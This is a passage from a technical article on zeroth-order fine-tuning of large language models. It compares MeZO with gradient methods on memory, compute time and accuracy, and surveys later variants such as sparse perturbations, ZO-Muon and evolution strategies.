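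Malladi and colleagues did not measure r, because that would take too much computation for a large model. They relied on measurements of other networks, which showed strong curvature in only a few directions. They also assumed that pretraining had already brought the model close to a solution of the new task. Their indirect evidence is that MeZO did not converge much faster when tuning far fewer parameters, with LoRA or a soft prompt, although it should have if d determined the speed of convergence.

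### Memory saved and time spent

Each MeZO step takes less graphics card time than an Adam step, but MeZO needs 32 times as many steps. With a model of 30 billion weights, Malladi and colleagues found that a MeZO step ran 7.74 times as fast as an Adam step on an eighth as many cards, which works out at about half the total card time. They warned that this result depended heavily on the implementation, and later measurements were less favourable to MeZO.

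*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several zeroth-order and gradient methods. For OPT-13B, MeZO needed 64 gigabytes of memory and Adam needed 245. MeZO therefore used about a quarter as much memory as Adam, whereas Malladi and colleagues had reported a twelfth. A MeZO step took 11.1 seconds on one card, and an Adam step took 19.4 seconds on four. If MeZO ran 32 times as many steps as Adam, it would use about 4.6 times as much card time. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* reports an even wider gap in card time for a model with 8 billion weights on film reviews. MeZO took 4 hours 52 minutes on one card, while LoRA with gradients took 14 minutes on two and scored 2.3 points higher.

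How well zeroth-order methods worked also depended on the difficulty of the task. When Zhang and colleagues tuned four models with LoRA, these methods did about as well as gradient-based training at choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event. They scored 4 to 8 points lower than Adam on WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking which of two nouns fits a gap.

### The exact slope as a baseline

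A shortfall like this may arise because the task is too hard for the model, because the difference of two losses is a poor measure of the slope, or because one random direction contains too little information. Computing the slope along u exactly helps to distinguish these causes.

Forward-mode automatic differentiation does this in one forward pass. It computes each intermediate result together with the rate at which that result changes along u. For the earlier example, ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at (2, 5), take u = (1, −1). The logarithm changes at rate 0.5, the product at 5 − 2 = 3, and the last term at 0.284. The total, 3.784, is the exact slope along u, called the directional derivative. This method doesn't require choosing μ, and it avoids the rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal losses. Multiplying the directional derivative by u gives the vector that the two-point estimate approximates.

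Zhang and colleagues included this method, and its accuracy on WinoGrande shows where the points went:

| Method | OPT-13B | LLaMA2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, with gradients | 68.9 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| Exact slope along one direction | 62.9 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 70.1 |
| Difference of two losses (MeZO) | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 68.7 |

Adam's scores show that the models could learn more from the task. Using the exact slope instead of the difference would have gained at most 1.4 points, so most of the shortfall came from using one random direction per step. On film reviews with a smaller model, the exact slope scored one to two points higher than differences and approached ordinary gradient descent, but only with more than 500 directions per step.

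The exact slope is more useful for testing estimators than for replacing them. It needed 134 gigabytes of memory on OPT-13B, more than twice as much as MeZO, and it requires access to the model's internals. In a 2026 position paper, Liu and colleagues call it a must for evaluating new estimators and report that none of the ten recent conference papers on zeroth-order training they examined had included it.

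### Choosing which weights to perturb

Most of the research since MeZO has tried to find better directions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse MeZO* that a MeZO step lowered the loss on its own batch about 90% of the time, but on a fresh batch only about half the time. An accurate slope guarantees a downhill direction only for the examples used to measure it. They noticed that the noise did more damage to large weights, so they perturbed only the small ones. This raised accuracy on RTE by nine points and made the search 3.5 times as fast.

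Wen, Song and colleagues (*Wanda-Guided Sparse Perturbations for Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimization*, 2026) used the task's own data to choose which weights to perturb. They ran 128 training examples through the model and scored each weight by its size times the strength of its input signal. The gradient for a weight is its input signal times an error signal from later layers, so weights with strong inputs tend to have large gradients. The top 5% of weights accounted for over 40% of the gradient's squared length. By the earlier formula for subspaces, perturbing only these weights allows about eight times as much guaranteed progress per step as perturbing all of them.

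Their average scores on six language tasks, for two models with about 3 billion weights each, were as follows:

| Weights tuned | LLaMA3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| All, with MeZO | 74.4 | 85.4 |
| A random selection | 76.4 | 86.0 |
| The smallest (Sparse MeZO) | 77.7 | 86.6 |
| Wen and colleagues' selection | 79.1 | 86.9 |
| All, with gradients | 86.5 | 87.5 |

MeZO was 12 points behind gradients on one model and 2 points behind on the other, although both have about the same number of weights, so something other than d determines how well the method works. Wen and colleagues also tuned Qwen models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on five reasoning tasks. MeZO improved on the untuned models by 6.4, 4.2, 8.1 and 7.2 points, so a tenfold increase in d did not reduce the gain. They did not report gradient results for those tasks, so it is unclear how much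 more the models could have learned. On the largest model, tuning with gradients needed 600 gigabytes of memory, compared with 99 for the sparse method.

ZO-Muon, the method in *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*, perturbs each layer's weight matrix within a random subspace. It then rescales the estimated update so that all its independent components have equal strength, a step borrowed from the gradient optimiser Muon. Without the subspace, this rescaling made MeZO worse, probably because it amplified the noise. With the subspace, the accuracy of a language model with 8 billion weights on RTE rose from 74.4% to 81.2%, compared with 92.0% using gradients. The accuracy of an image classifier sorting photographs into 100 classes rose from 47.3% to 72.4%, compared with 91.7% using gradients.

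Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, trained a small network to set the perturbations. The network needs training only once per language model, and it beat earlier zeroth-order methods in 82.1% of model-task combinations.

### The help that prompts give

In preliminary tests, MeZO worked only when a prompt made the new task resemble pretraining. The prompt "It was ___" does this for film reviews by turning the task into word prediction, which the model was pretrained to do. The theory also depends on this resemblance, since it assumes that the model starts near a solution.

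Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the matching prompt on RoBERTa-large. MeZO's accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.4% to 79.2%, while gradient descent lost only 0.1 points. But on RTE, gradient descent lost more than MeZO, 9.5 points against 8.3. Removing the prompt can therefore make a task harder for both methods.

Liu and colleagues tested MeZO and three of its successors, including Sparse MeZO, on Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. Without matching prompts, most of the methods lost substantial accuracy and their ranking changed. A method that ranks first with a prompt may therefore do so because it suits an easy problem. They want researchers to report results with and without matching prompts.

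MeZO can perform poorly even with its original prompts. In the ZO-Muon experiments, which used those prompts, MeZO reached 53.0% accuracy on RTE with Gemma2-2B, compared with about 50% for guessing and 84.0% for tuning all the weights with gradients.

### Underexplored or underpowered

Liu and colleagues conclude that zeroth-order optimisation is "underexplored, not underpowered". Several of them also worked on the benchmark and on ZO-Muon, so they are arguing partly for their own line of research.

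They answer two opposite views. The first is that attacks on image classifiers, tuned prompts and convergence theorems have already shown that the method works. They reply that images and prompts have few variables compared with weights, so the spread of the estimates hardly matters there, and that the theorems leave out limits on queries, memory and communication. They overstate the first point for images, where ZOO needed millions of queries and later attacks reduced that number by exploiting coarse grids and loose limits on each pixel. But they are right that success with 268,203 variables, or with 500, could not show what would happen with billions.

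The other view is that the spread of the estimates grows with d and so rules out large models. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) still describes noisy updates, slow convergence and unstable training at this scale. Liu and colleagues attribute these problems to perturbing every weight independently, and recommend perturbing within subspaces. They add that machines working together need to exchange only a slope and a seed for each direction, rather than a whole gradient. Without a backward pass, a chain of graphics cards that each hold part of a model would also spend less time waiting for one another. These are mostly proposals, and training with gradients has been faster in measurements so far.

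The fine-tuning experiments contradict the strict form of the pessimistic view, since 40,000 queries would be far too few if the number needed were proportional to d. They support a weaker form, in which the method saves memory but takes longer and usually learns less on harder tasks.

The comparison changes when the objective has no usable gradient, as when a program marks a model's finished answer right or wrong. The usual method then is reinforcement learning, which also has to estimate a gradient from noisy scores. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used such scores to tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, without restricting the search to a subspace. They report better results than established reinforcement learning implementations in several respects, including stability and performance across different starting models.

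Training from scratch is harder because it doesn't start from a pretrained model that is already near a solution. Most attempts have used small networks. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model that computes only with whole numbers, which makes ordinary backpropagation difficult. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional model trained with plain gradient descent, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, though the two had different designs. Each update used up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies of the model, while MeZO uses two. Sarkar and colleagues found that such large numbers were necessary and concluded that two-point methods are unsuitable for pretraining.
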